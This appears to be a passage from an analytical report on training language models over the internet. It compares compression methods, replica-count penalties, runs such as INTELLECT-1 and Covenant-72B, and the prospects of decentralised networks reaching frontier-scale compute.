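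The heavy compression, which sent only 64 of 4,096 numbers (1.6%), probably also reduced the model's quality somewhat. When Sarfi and colleagues trained a 512-million-weight model with 50 steps between exchanges, SparseLoCo beat DiLoCo only when it sent considerably more than that, and it did best at 6% to 12%. At 1.6% with eight replicas, its loss was 2.89, against 2.81 for DiLoCo. Covenant-72B exchanged updates more often, which makes low percentages less harmful, so the small experiment doesn't show how large the effect was in Covenant-72B.

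### Splitting the model between machines

In pipelines such as SWARM, no participant needs a full copy of the model, but machines must frequently send each other activations, which are very large unless compressed. This is less of a problem in large models because of the square-cube law, by which doubling the width of the layers doubles the computation a machine does for each megabyte it sends.

Methods that exchange whole updates can benefit in a similar way if the batches grow too. The computation in one step depends on the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, whereas the size of an update depends only on the number of weights. In simulations by Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, a model with 100 billion weights could therefore be trained over roughly the same connection as one with 1 billion, as long as the replicas kept training during the exchange.

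Pluralis went further with a method it calls Protocol Models. According to Epoch AI, the method restricts the activations of each layer to a small "subspace", which compresses them by a factor of up to 100. A model like Covenant-72B has 8,192 numbers per token. If each such list of numbers were a combination of the same 80 or so basic patterns, a machine would only have to send about 80 numbers, one for the amount of each pattern. Pluralis used the method to train a model with 8 billion weights, and another with 7.5 billion on a network of volunteers.

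With a hundredfold reduction, the connection would no longer be the bottleneck for a chain of 80 homes that each hold one layer of Covenant-72B. Each home would upload the activations and gradients for one text in 0.09 seconds instead of about 9. Computing one layer for that text takes about 11 trillion FLOP, or 0.2 seconds on a graphics card that sustains 50 trillion per second. The chain would need almost four years to process the full 1.1 trillion tokens, with most of that time spent on computing, but more chains could share the work.

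This calculation leaves a lot out. At 30 milliseconds per connection, a text takes more than two seconds to travel each way along the chain, so the machines have to process many texts at once to avoid sitting idle. Several chains would also have to combine their updates, using DiLoCo or something like it. The largest models Epoch lists for this method are about a ninth the size of Covenant-72B.

Epoch also mentions projects that divide a model by its "experts", the specialised sub-networks that some models contain. Only a few experts process any given token, and different nodes can hold different experts.

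### Replicas drift apart

Low-communication training often produces a slightly worse model than ordinary training. While replicas train alone on different text, their weights drift apart. Averaging weights that have moved in conflicting directions is less useful than making small, frequent corrections, as ordinary training does.

Koneputugodage and colleagues give a formula for how far this can go. If η is the size of the inner steps and σ² measures how much gradients vary from batch to batch, then the average squared distance between two replicas is at most

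**2 × η² × σ² × H × F**

F is 1 for DiLoCo, and 2 for the gossip method when it does all its averaging in the background. The squared distance between replicas can therefore grow in proportion to H. Raising H from 50 to 500 steps allows the squared distance to grow tenfold, and the distance itself about threefold. The formula explains why H cannot grow indefinitely, but it doesn't predict how much a larger H will harm training. It assumes a simpler optimiser than developers use, and Koneputugodage and colleagues found that the distance between replicas was a poor guide to how well their models trained.

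Larger models seem to tolerate infrequent exchanges better. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports tests at Google with values of H up to 300. Loss rose with H, but less steeply in larger models.

### The price of more replicas

Charles and colleagues also measured how adding replicas affects loss when the total amount of training text stays the same. The table gives the change in loss compared with data parallelism for H = 30.

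| Weights in the model | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not reported |

Training with two replicas can do better than ordinary training, partly because the outer optimiser helps on its own. Charles and colleagues found that it lowered the loss even with one replica, where there is nothing to exchange. The penalty for using eight replicas shrinks steadily as models grow. With four, it stops shrinking and is about the same at 10 billion weights as at 2.4 billion, though Charles and colleagues did not tune the largest model's settings separately.

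Small differences in loss can matter, because lowering the loss by even 1% takes a lot of extra computing. Epoch AI estimates from these experiments that going from one replica to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computing by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 replicas (about 8^4.4) would need about 6 times as much computing as centralised training (1.5^4.4). Epoch presents this as a naive extrapolation.

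Other readings of the same data give different estimates. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to their results in which loss is proportional to N^−0.0985 × R^0.0116, where N is the number of weights and R the number of replicas. They trained on 20 tokens per weight, so computing grows with the square of N. To keep the loss constant, computing must therefore grow in proportion to R^0.236, which means 1.6 times as much for eight replicas as for one, and almost 9 times as much for 10,000. In the results for the model with 2.4 billion weights alone, eight replicas need about 1.35 times the computing of one, which extrapolates to just under 4 times at 10,000. All the figures for 10,000 replicas extrapolate more than a thousandfold from measurements on eight.

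The penalty can also be much larger than in Google's experiments. With 50 steps between exchanges, Sarfi and colleagues found that DiLoCo's loss was 4.5% higher than ordinary training's with eight replicas and 8.9% higher with 32. SparseLoCo reduced these gaps to 3.3% and 7.1% when it sent the percentage of changes that worked best. One likely reason for the larger penalty is that Charles and colleagues searched for the best batch size in every set-up, while Sarfi and colleagues used large batches on a short run, which allowed only about 49 exchanges with eight replicas.

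A better way of averaging the replicas' updates might help. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) borrowed an idea from methods for merging separately fine-tuned models. Their method, IsoLoCo, splits each layer's combined update into independent directions and gives them all the same strength, so that a few don't dominate. On a model with 178 million weights, it beat DiLoCo by a margin that grew as they added replicas, up to 128. It narrows the gap to ordinary training but doesn't close it.

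These extrapolations ignore other limits that appear with thousands of replicas. In Covenant-72B, each participant processed almost 400,000 tokens per step. If 10,000 participants did the same, they would process 118 billion tokens in one round of 30 steps and use up the training text in about nine rounds, leaving very few opportunities to combine what they had learned. Smaller batches would allow more rounds, but each replica's updates would be noisier.

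Downloads are a problem too. In Covenant-72B, every participant downloads everyone else's update, because each selects different positions. With 10,000 participants, each would download 20 terabytes per round, which would take more than three days at 500 megabits per second. A server could add up the updates and send each participant the total, but that would make the network centralised again.

DiLoCo and most of its successors don't reduce the memory that training needs. DiLoCo increases it, because every replica also stores a copy of the last shared weights and the outer momentum. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues calculate that it needs two-thirds more memory than data parallelism for the weights and the optimiser's records. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of this extra data in the computer's ordinary memory and load one fragment at a time onto the chip, which cuts the increase there to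 about 2% for a model with 100 billion weights. The rest of the replica still has to fit on the chip, so these methods make it easier to take part with a slower connection but not with a smaller machine.

Nearly all the measured penalties come from small models or few replicas. Google's comparisons with ordinary training go up to 10 billion weights with four replicas and 9 billion with eight, all on its own hardware. Researchers have tried 32 replicas with 512 million weights and 128 replicas with 178 million. The large models trained over the internet, such as Covenant-72B with SparseLoCo and Nous Research's Consilience with DeMo, are far larger, but none has a matching run in a data centre. Sarfi and colleagues say a matching run for Covenant-72B was not feasible because of its cost. Nobody therefore knows how much less computing the same model would have needed on a single cluster.

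## What have training runs over the internet produced so far?

Groups of contributors have trained working language models over the internet. The strongest of these models, Covenant-72B, does nearly as well on standard tests as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres and released in 2023. Anyone with suitable data-centre hardware could join Covenant-72B's training run. A rival company, 0G Labs, says it trained a larger model months earlier, but the experiment it refers to was a short test on an artificially slowed network.

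The table lists the main pre-training runs. Most of the FLOP figures are estimates based on six FLOP per weight per token. For the Pluralis model, Epoch AI gives only a range that covers several runs. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, with four options per question, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. The scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who tested their own model and its rivals.

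| Run | Weights | Training text | FLOP | Hardware per participant | Who could join | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² | 8 H100 GPUs | Approved contributors, up to 14 nodes | 32.7 |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10²³ | — | Approved contributors | 24.2 |
| Pluralis 8B (2025) | 8 billion | — | 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ | Enough memory for part of the model | — | — |
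| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 8 B200 GPUs | Anyone, up to 20 per round | 67.1 |
| DiLoCoX-107B (2025) | 107 billion | 4,000 steps on a small collection | — | 20 nodes of 8 A800 GPUs | No outside contributors named | — |

### Who took part, and with what hardware

Prime Intellect's first trial ran in three countries on two continents, and *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) reports that the chips spent 90% to 95% of their time computing. The method did well with two or four replicas of the model. With eight, the model learned less from the same amount of computing than it did with ordinary data parallelism, at least in a short run.

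The company then organised INTELLECT-1, whose contributors it approved in advance. At the peak they supplied 14 nodes of eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each, or 112 GPUs. The nodes trained separately for 100 steps at a time, which took about 38 minutes, and then stopped to exchange updates. Epoch AI puts the exchange at 7 minutes, while Lidin and colleagues give 8.3 minutes with about 14 nodes. On either figure, the GPUs were computing a little over 80% of the time, less than in the earlier trial.

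These nodes needed good connections as well as good chips. At 8 bits per number, an update for 10 billion weights takes 10 gigabytes. If 14 nodes pass it around a ring, each has to upload almost 19 gigabytes. Uploading that in 8.3 minutes requires about 300 Mbps, five times the home upload speed in Epoch's example.

Nous Research also chose who could take part in Consilience 40B, which it trained with DeMo on its Psyche network.

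Pluralis has done the most to lower the hardware requirement, by splitting the model between machines so each holds only part of it. Training a model with 8 billion weights takes about 128 gigabytes of memory, several times what a gaming card holds. Pluralis's volunteer run, with 7.5 billion weights, comes closest of all these runs to the popular idea of people training a model together on their own computers, but it is also the smallest.

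Covenant AI took a different route with Covenant-72B. It kept the hardware requirement high but let strangers in, so it needed a way to reject bad work. It ran the project on Bittensor, a blockchain whose community supplies computing power for AI tasks, and used a scoring system called Gauntlet. Each round went as follows:

1. Participants trained for 20 minutes on text that the system had assigned to them.
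2. They uploaded their compressed updates to their own storage space at Cloudflare, a US internet company.
3. A validator scored the updates and announced which ones to use.
4. Every participant downloaded those updates and applied them to its own replica.

The validator tests an update by applying it to the model and measuring how much the loss falls on a small sample of text. It tests only some participants each round and keeps a running ranking of them, so a single lucky result has little effect on a participant's rank. It also runs quick checks on every participant, such as whether their replica still matches the shared model.

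The obvious way to cheat is to copy another participant's update, since participants can download each other's updates. To catch this, the validator compares how much an update helps on the participant's assigned text with how much it helps on other text. An update should help more on the assigned text if the participant trained on it, an advantage that a copied update lacks. If the update helps more on the other text, the participant gets a negative score.

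The run went on for 6,190 rounds. At about 21 minutes each, that comes to roughly three months.

Anyone could join the run, but Lidin and colleagues still directed it. They prepared the training text and hosted it for participants to download. When progress stalled after about 110,000 steps, they reduced the outer optimiser's step size from 1 to 0.65, which helped. Every update went through Cloudflare's storage, so participants never had to connect to one another directly. This made it easier to cope with slow or unreliable participants, but it also made the run depend on a single company with a known address.

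### How good the models are

Lidin and colleagues gave six models the same seven tests, which cover school science, common sense and general knowledge. The last column in the table is a simple average of the seven scores.

| Model | Where it was trained | FLOP | MMLU | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 71.3 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 69.6 |
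| LLM360 K2 (65 billion weights) | Data centre | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 69.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Data centre | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7 | 61.3 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 57.7 |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 49.0 |

Covenant-72B scores higher than LLaMA-2-70B on two of the seven tests, MMLU and the easier of two science exams, and lower on the other five. It trails most on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, where it scores 44.0 against 49.4. Compared with K2, an openly documented model from the LLM360 project, it scores higher on three tests and lower on four. This is a good result for a model trained with less computing than either.

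These scores don't isolate the effect of training over the internet. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and developers have since become much better at selecting training text. The three models also differ in their tokenisers (the software that cuts text into tokens) and training recipes. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, and they suspect that different data and recipes explain most of their model's lower scores. The same could be true of its higher scores, although they also saw gains on those tests in small experiments that compared their method with ordinary training on the same data.

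The MMLU result shows how much the choice of training text can matter. For the last 1.3% of training, Covenant AI switched from ordinary web pages to a richer mixture, over a quarter of which consisted of instructions and answers. Before the switch, the model scored 62.5 on MMLU, the best-known of the seven tests, three points below LLaMA-2-70B. Afterwards it scored 67.1, so its lead over LLaMA-2-70B on that test came entirely from this final phase. Four of the other six scores fell slightly. Using better text at the end of training is a legitimate technique.

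Covenant AI also made a chat version by fine-tuning the model on another 14.8 billion tokens, outside the network. It beats LLaMA-2-70B's chat version on eight of 13 tests and K2's on four. It is the best of the three at following precise instructions (64.7, against 45.5 for K2 and 40.7 for LLaMA-2) and at competition mathematics. On grade-school maths problems it scores 63.9, well below K2's 79.0, and on one test of multi-step reasoning even the small LLaMA-2-7B chat model does better.

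The evidence is mixed on whether training over the internet made INTELLECT-1 worse. From scores the developers reported, Epoch AI estimates that the model would get about 98 on Epoch's capability index, which combines many tests. That is similar to the score of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which Alibaba trained at around the same time with about the same amount of computing. This suggests that training over the internet did little harm. But LLaMA-2-7B, which is older and used about 1.4 times as much computing, beats INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests. On MMLU, INTELLECT-1 scores only eight points above guessing.

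Consilience did worst. It has four times as many weights as INTELLECT-1 and used almost five times as much computation, yet it scores lower on every test and does no better than guessing on MMLU. Its training text may be part of the reason, since it included a multilingual collection and a lot of computer code, while these tests are in English. Lidin and colleagues also tested weights from the first stage of a run they describe as ongoing, and they used different software because the usual program could not run the model. Even so, the result suggests that the number of weights, which these projects tend to advertise, is not a reliable way to judge them.

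### The claim to a 107-billion-weight model

Covenant AI calls its run the largest of its kind. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, disputes this in a March 2026 press release. It says it had trained a 107-billion-weight model eight months earlier, on "standard consumer bandwidth", and that this remains the largest decentralised model on record.

The claim is based on a paper that 0G wrote with a subsidiary of the telecoms operator China Mobile. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines DiLoCo with pipeline parallelism. It also compresses the updates and lets the replicas keep training during exchanges, applying each average one round late. Without these changes, three sites in the paper's example would train a 100-billion-weight model for about eight minutes and then wait more than an hour for the updates to cross 1 Gbps links.

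The method is sensible, but the experiment doesn't support the claim that 0G makes for it. Qi and colleagues used 160 A800 GPUs in 20 nodes and limited the traffic between replicas to 1 Gbps with a software tool to imitate a slow network. That is still far more than a typical home connection can upload. They don't mention outside contributors, separate locations, or adding the long delays and sudden dropouts of the real internet.

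The training was also short, lasting 4,000 steps. It used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million tokens. Covenant-72B's training text was more than 10,000 times as large.

The final loss was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary data parallelism. That is a perplexity of 67 rather than 49, so the model was noticeably worse at predicting the next token, though Qi and colleagues call the difference negligible. Most of the gap came from compression, since the loss without it was 4.02. A model with only 1.3 billion weights reached 4.27 after the same number of steps with the same general method, so the larger model's other 106 billion weights had barely begun to make a difference. The paper gives no scores on tests such as MMLU, and a model at this stage would have scored poorly on them.

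0G also advertises a 357-fold gain over ordinary training. The figure compares speeds on the same slowed-down network, where ordinary data parallelism processed 10.4 tokens per second and DiLoCoX processed 3,728. The improvement is real, but at 3,728 tokens per second the same machines would need more than nine years to process the text Covenant-72B was trained on.

Qi and colleagues showed that their software can train a model of this size over a low-bandwidth connection without stalling. Engineers have good reason to test that before attempting a full run. 0G calls the result a trained 107-billion-weight model, which is misleading.

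0G may have recognised the problem, because the same press release announced that it had begun to retrain the model in public. 0G Labs promised to document the process throughout and to release all weights, intermediate versions and test results once it finished. Three days later, 0G published a post titled "Why verification matters for decentralized AI training" in *The ØG Newsroom*. The promised weights and test results would allow a proper comparison with Covenant-72B, which the short experiment of 2025 does not.

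### What outsiders can check

Covenant AI has made its quality claims easy to test. Lidin and colleagues released the final weights and several intermediate versions under a licence that lets anyone use them, and they list the exact software behind their scores. The weights of INTELLECT-1 and Consilience are also public, so anyone with enough hardware can rerun the whole comparison. This matters because Covenant AI published the comparison and competes with two of the projects in it.

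Participation is harder to verify. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants by going through the IDs on the Bittensor blockchain, which outsiders can also do. They regard 70 as a minimum because an ID can pass from one owner to another, but the number of separate people could be lower if some used several IDs. The IDs also don't show where the servers are, so a regulator who wanted to know how many countries or data centres were involved couldn't work it out from them. Machines with eight B200 GPUs are mostly in commercial data centres, and several participants could have rented theirs from the same provider.

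Outsiders cannot verify most of the developers' efficiency figures, such as the share of time that chips spent computing, because the finished weights contain no trace of connection speeds or waiting times. For Covenant-72B, the reported 70 seconds between training periods is inconsistent with the reported connection speeds.

Covenant-72B took about eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 had some 16 months earlier. The number of GPUs grew far less. INTELLECT-1 used up to 112 at once, and 20 Covenant participants with the minimum hardware would have had 160. Much of the increase therefore came from newer chips and about three months of almost continuous training. Both runs used server-class chips, so they provide little evidence of what thousands of home computers could do together.

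## Could a decentralised network train a frontier model?

A decentralised network probably could not train a frontier model this decade, mainly for lack of hardware. In theory, current methods could handle a frontier-sized run over ordinary internet connections, but no decentralised project has gathered more than a tiny fraction of the chips needed. Epoch AI reached this conclusion in December 2025, and later evidence mostly supports it.

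### Could the connections cope?

INTELLECT-1 used only two techniques to reduce traffic, infrequent exchanges and 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI calculates what a similar run could do with more. Sending only a quarter of the numbers, at 4 bits each, would cut each update to an eighth of its size, so the same links could serve a model eight times as large. That model would also need about eight times as much text, so the computing would rise 64-fold. If the replicas kept training while their updates were in transit, the model could double in size again, which would quadruple the computing. Together, these changes would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵.

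Covenant-72B has since compressed its updates much further, to 0.22 bits per weight. At that rate, an update for a trillion-weight model would be 27 gigabytes. A 60 Mbps home connection could upload it in about an hour, and a 1 Gbps line in under four minutes.

*Agora* (2026) describes a system that would let anyone use consumer hardware to join a pre-training run. In tests on models with about a billion weights, training still worked when some machines were ten times as fast as others. It got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in averaging the updates, and it recovered once the system dropped the failing machines.

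A model with a billion weights is tiny by current standards, though. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of both fields, finds promising results mainly for models with a few billion weights. Nobody has combined all of these methods in one large training run, and Epoch AI expects some of them to fail at scale, but not enough to make bandwidth the limiting factor soon.

### How fast is the gap closing?

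When Epoch AI made its comparison, the largest decentralised pre-training runs had used about a thousandth of the computing behind Grok 4, the largest run it knew of. But decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and frontier runs only 5-fold. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 every year. Over five years that makes 4⁵ = 1,024, enough to close a thousandfold gap. Epoch's own answer is five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000. (Consilience 40B, the largest run on its list, used about 1,700 times less computing than Grok 4.)

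The 20-fold rate started from a very small base. Epoch counts a 600,000-fold increase since 2020, so the first projects must have used around 10¹⁸ FLOP or less, which one modern data-centre GPU can do in under an hour. Going from one machine to a hundred is much easier than going from a hundred to a hundred thousand.

Growth already looks slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 had 16 months earlier. That is a little under 5-fold a year, about the same as the frontier's growth, so the gap would not close at that rate. At 10-fold a year, closing a thousandfold gap would take ten years. Two runs by different teams don't make a reliable trend, and a single well-funded project could change it.

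Nobody outside the leading companies knows how large the gap is now. There seems to be no well-documented public estimate of the computing used to train any closed frontier model of 2026. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from the year before, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That figure is uncertain because it relies on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. Some outsiders have guessed that the largest models of early 2026 used roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, based on assumed numbers of chips and training times. If they are right, those models used about 2,000 times as much training computing as Covenant-72B.

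The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* keeps the 5-fold rate for frontier models, but growth is uneven. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although it probably used more in total once its experiments are included.

### How large could a network grow?

Epoch AI looks at the largest networks built for other purposes to see how far the growth could go. In Folding@home, volunteers lend their computers to simulate how proteins move. The project peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2020, when many people joined to help COVID-19 research. A network that held this peak for 100 days would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023.

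This estimate is generous, since it assumes that volunteers would sustain a short peak for 100 days and that training would use their machines as efficiently as the protein simulations did. Long puts the peak at only 1.2 × 10¹⁸, which would halve the total. He also notes that 1.4 million of the more than two million devices were CPUs, general-purpose processors that are far slower than GPUs at training.

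But home hardware has improved since 2020. A good gaming card that sustains 50 trillion operations per second would contribute 4.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 100 days of running continuously, so about 1.2 million cards could match Grok 4's training compute in that time. Folding@home shows that a project can recruit that many people, at least for a while. However, if training with thousands of replicas takes about six times as much compute, as Epoch's extrapolation suggests, the network would need about seven million cards.

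Bitcoin is a more encouraging precedent because it pays participants in coins when their machines, known as miners, win a race to solve a guessing puzzle. The network's capacity is 943 exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second, and the mining company IREN reported spending $30 million per exahash. Epoch multiplies these figures to value the network's hardware and infrastructure at a little under $30 billion. Epoch says this would pay for an AI site of about a gigawatt, which could carry out a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

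The price is about right, since Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the cost of that data centre in Memphis at $35.8 billion for 946 megawatts. However, Bitcoin miners' chips can only make the guesses that mining requires and could not train a model, so the comparison only shows how much money a decentralised network can attract.

| Hardware | FLOP per second | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B's network, average over the run | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10²³ |
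| Folding@home at its peak | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| A million gaming cards | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| A gigawatt site for the price of Bitcoin's hardware | 3 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| Colossus 2 in August 2026, at 30% of its maximum | 7 × 10²⁰ | 6 × 10²⁷ |

The first row is lower than Epoch's own figure for Covenant AI's network, 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. But the finished run used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP over about three months, which averages about a fifteenth of that rate. Epoch's figure is close to the theoretical maximum of 200 B200 chips and may not account for the time and capacity wasted in real training.

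From these precedents, Epoch AI concludes that the largest networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and could keep growing at their present rate for three to six years. But if frontier training compute kept growing 5-fold a year from Grok 4, released in July 2025, it would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, which even a network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin would only just have matched.

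### Would payment attract enough hardware?

Long agrees that volunteers alone can't compete. By his count, Folding@home's peak capacity was about 1/300 that of the 350,000 chips Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. He proposes paying contributors with shares in the model. Shareholders could use the model or sell access to it, so people would join whichever project they expected to produce the most valuable model. Those with the cheapest electricity and hardware would earn the most.

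The scheme depends on nobody being able to extract the weights. If someone could copy the finished model into a data centre, they could run it more cheaply than the network and undercut the owners, whose shares would lose their value. Long therefore wants extracting the weights to take more computing than retraining the model from scratch. Contributors to INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B can't be paid this way because those models' weights are public.

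Long cites Bitcoin's electricity use as evidence that paying people to contribute computing works. Miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while Meta's 350,000 chips would draw 0.24 gigawatts at full power. He concludes that a protocol with the right incentives can assemble a hundred times as much computing as any company.

That comparison is out of date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, and cites forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026. Bitcoin's lead over either company would then be about threefold.

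Power is also a poor measure here, because AI hardware costs far more per watt. On the assumptions behind Epoch's $30 billion, Bitcoin's machines cost roughly $2 billion per gigawatt, while Colossus 2 cost about $38 billion per gigawatt. Seventeen gigawatts of AI hardware at that price would cost around $640 billion. By value, the companies are ahead. According to a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. At that rate, it would take about nine months to spend as much as all of Bitcoin's hardware is worth.

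Long's claim that most hardware lies outside any one company's control is better supported. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers used less than half of those in operation. Google, the largest owner, had about a quarter of the total.

Most of the rest is already in use, though. Companies use the chips for tasks such as choosing what people see on social media and running open-weight models. Tight supply pushed up the price of renting a GPU by about 30% in 2026. A decentralised project has to outbid other customers or find machines they don't want. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, according to SpaceX's share-offering document (quoted in Willison, 2026). Someone with a large cluster would have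 to turn down this kind of money for a share in a model that doesn't exist yet.

The share of the world's chips left for others may also shrink. OpenAI and Anthropic together used an estimated 15% to 20% of operating AI computing at the end of 2025. In a simple example from Epoch AI, they start at 20%, expand a third faster than everyone else and reach about 80% within five years, around the time a decentralised network might otherwise catch up.

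Long responds to the objection about cost by arguing that decentralised computing can be cheap. Like Brukhman, he points to cheap electricity, for instance from landfill-gas plants, and to the saving on cooling, which he puts at about 40% of a data centre's operating costs. He considers the model's quality more important than the cost of training it, because the owners of the best model could recover a higher cost from its many users.

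The savings would have to be very large to cover the lost efficiency. If each gaming PC draws 400 watts, 1.2 million of them would use about 1.15 billion kilowatt-hours in 100 days, and a sixfold penalty would raise this to nearly 7 billion. Judging by Epoch AI's emissions figures, training Grok 4 took about 310 million kilowatt-hours, roughly a twentieth as much. Free electricity would solve the problem, but few homes have it. A network of data-centre chips would do better because it could use more efficient hardware and fewer replicas, but it would have to pay data-centre prices. The argument about price can't be settled without standard comparisons, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* calls for, of what it costs in dollars to train the same model on each kind of infrastructure.

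Long also addresses the problem that a network must be enormous before it produces anything valuable. He would begin with small, specialised models, such as image generators for one subject, and use the income and growing membership to work up to a frontier run. This is plausible, but the one large test of paying contributors so far, the Covenant-72B run, had only about 24 active participants at a time, even though Bittensor rewards contributors in its own cryptocurrency. The run's hardware requirement and cap on updates partly explain the low number, but the organisers had planned for more participants.

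One donor has made possible a larger training run than Covenant-72B. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces that Marin, an open research project, is training a model on computing donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. The model uses 23 billion of its weights for each token and will train on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is five times the compute used for Covenant-72B, but about 1/200 of the compute used for Grok 4.

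If payment did succeed, the owners of big clusters could join too, as Long points out. They would bring a lot of hardware but also receive most of the shares, so the network might reach the frontier only by giving most of its ownership to the companies it was meant to compete with.

### Why large companies spread out their training

Large companies have the chips but struggle to find enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run at 23 data centres across the eastern United States, each beside a gas power plant with spare capacity. One organisation would coordinate all the sites. The run would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times as much as was used to train Grok 4.

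The sites would use ordinary data parallelism, so the model would not lose quality as it can with DiLoCo. The calculation goes as follows:

- The model has 72 trillion weights and trains on batches of 1.1 billion tokens. To finish in 100 days, the sites must process each batch in about 5 seconds.
- Epoch allows 5% of this time, or a quarter of a second, for exchanging gradients.
- The fibre route is 4,800 kilometres long, and a signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel it.
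- At 16 bits per weight, the gradient contains about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bits. A link carrying 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second needs about 0.2 seconds to send it, so the exchange just fits.

Each link would carry 100 million times as much data per second as a 60 Mbps home upload connection. The whole network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks of chips. A company that can afford the chips can therefore easily afford the fibre, and cheaper communication would save everyone else less than 1% of the total.

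Companies have already tried this on a smaller scale. Epoch AI says Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and NVIDIA tested the approach on a model with 340 billion weights, using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch still expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can get enough power for it. Long links add points of failure, every site needs its own permits, and a future training method might require more communication than the links can carry.

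Limits on the length of training runs may also push developers to spread training across sites. Runs have been getting longer, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. Its central estimate is that frontier runs will reach that length in 2027. After that, a company that wants a larger run will need more chips working at once, possibly at more sites.

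Methods for slow connections can help these companies too, by letting them reuse older hardware and cope with broken chips, as Epoch AI notes. A new way to save bandwidth makes a volunteer network more practical, but doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the frontier.

### The limit inside data centres

Even the fastest data centres can't add chips to a single training run indefinitely. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that a three-month run becomes inefficient beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4. With more chips, each one gets a smaller piece of every calculation. Multiplying two square grids of numbers with d rows and columns takes about 2d³ operations but moves only 3d² numbers in and out of memory. Halving d therefore cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the data movement by only a factor of four. If the pieces get small enough, the chips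 spend most of their time waiting for data.

A company could pay for that inefficiency, but at around 2 × 10³¹ FLOP it would reach what Epoch calls the latency wall. In Epoch's example of a model with 120 layers, tensor parallelism delays each update by at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds. A three-month training run therefore has time for about 1.8 billion updates. With 4 million tokens per batch, the model can train on about 7 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At the usual 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for almost 400 trillion weights, and adding chips would not make a larger model possible.

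A pipeline of homes would reach a similar limit much sooner. Suppose 120 homes hold one layer each and a message takes 30 milliseconds to reach the next home. The text has to pass through every home and the corrections have to come back, which takes at least 7.2 seconds per update. With the same batch size, the largest possible three-month run would be about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3's batches of 63 million tokens would raise that to over 10²⁷ FLOP. Latency alone therefore doesn't rule out a frontier-sized run, but the developers would have to use very large batches.

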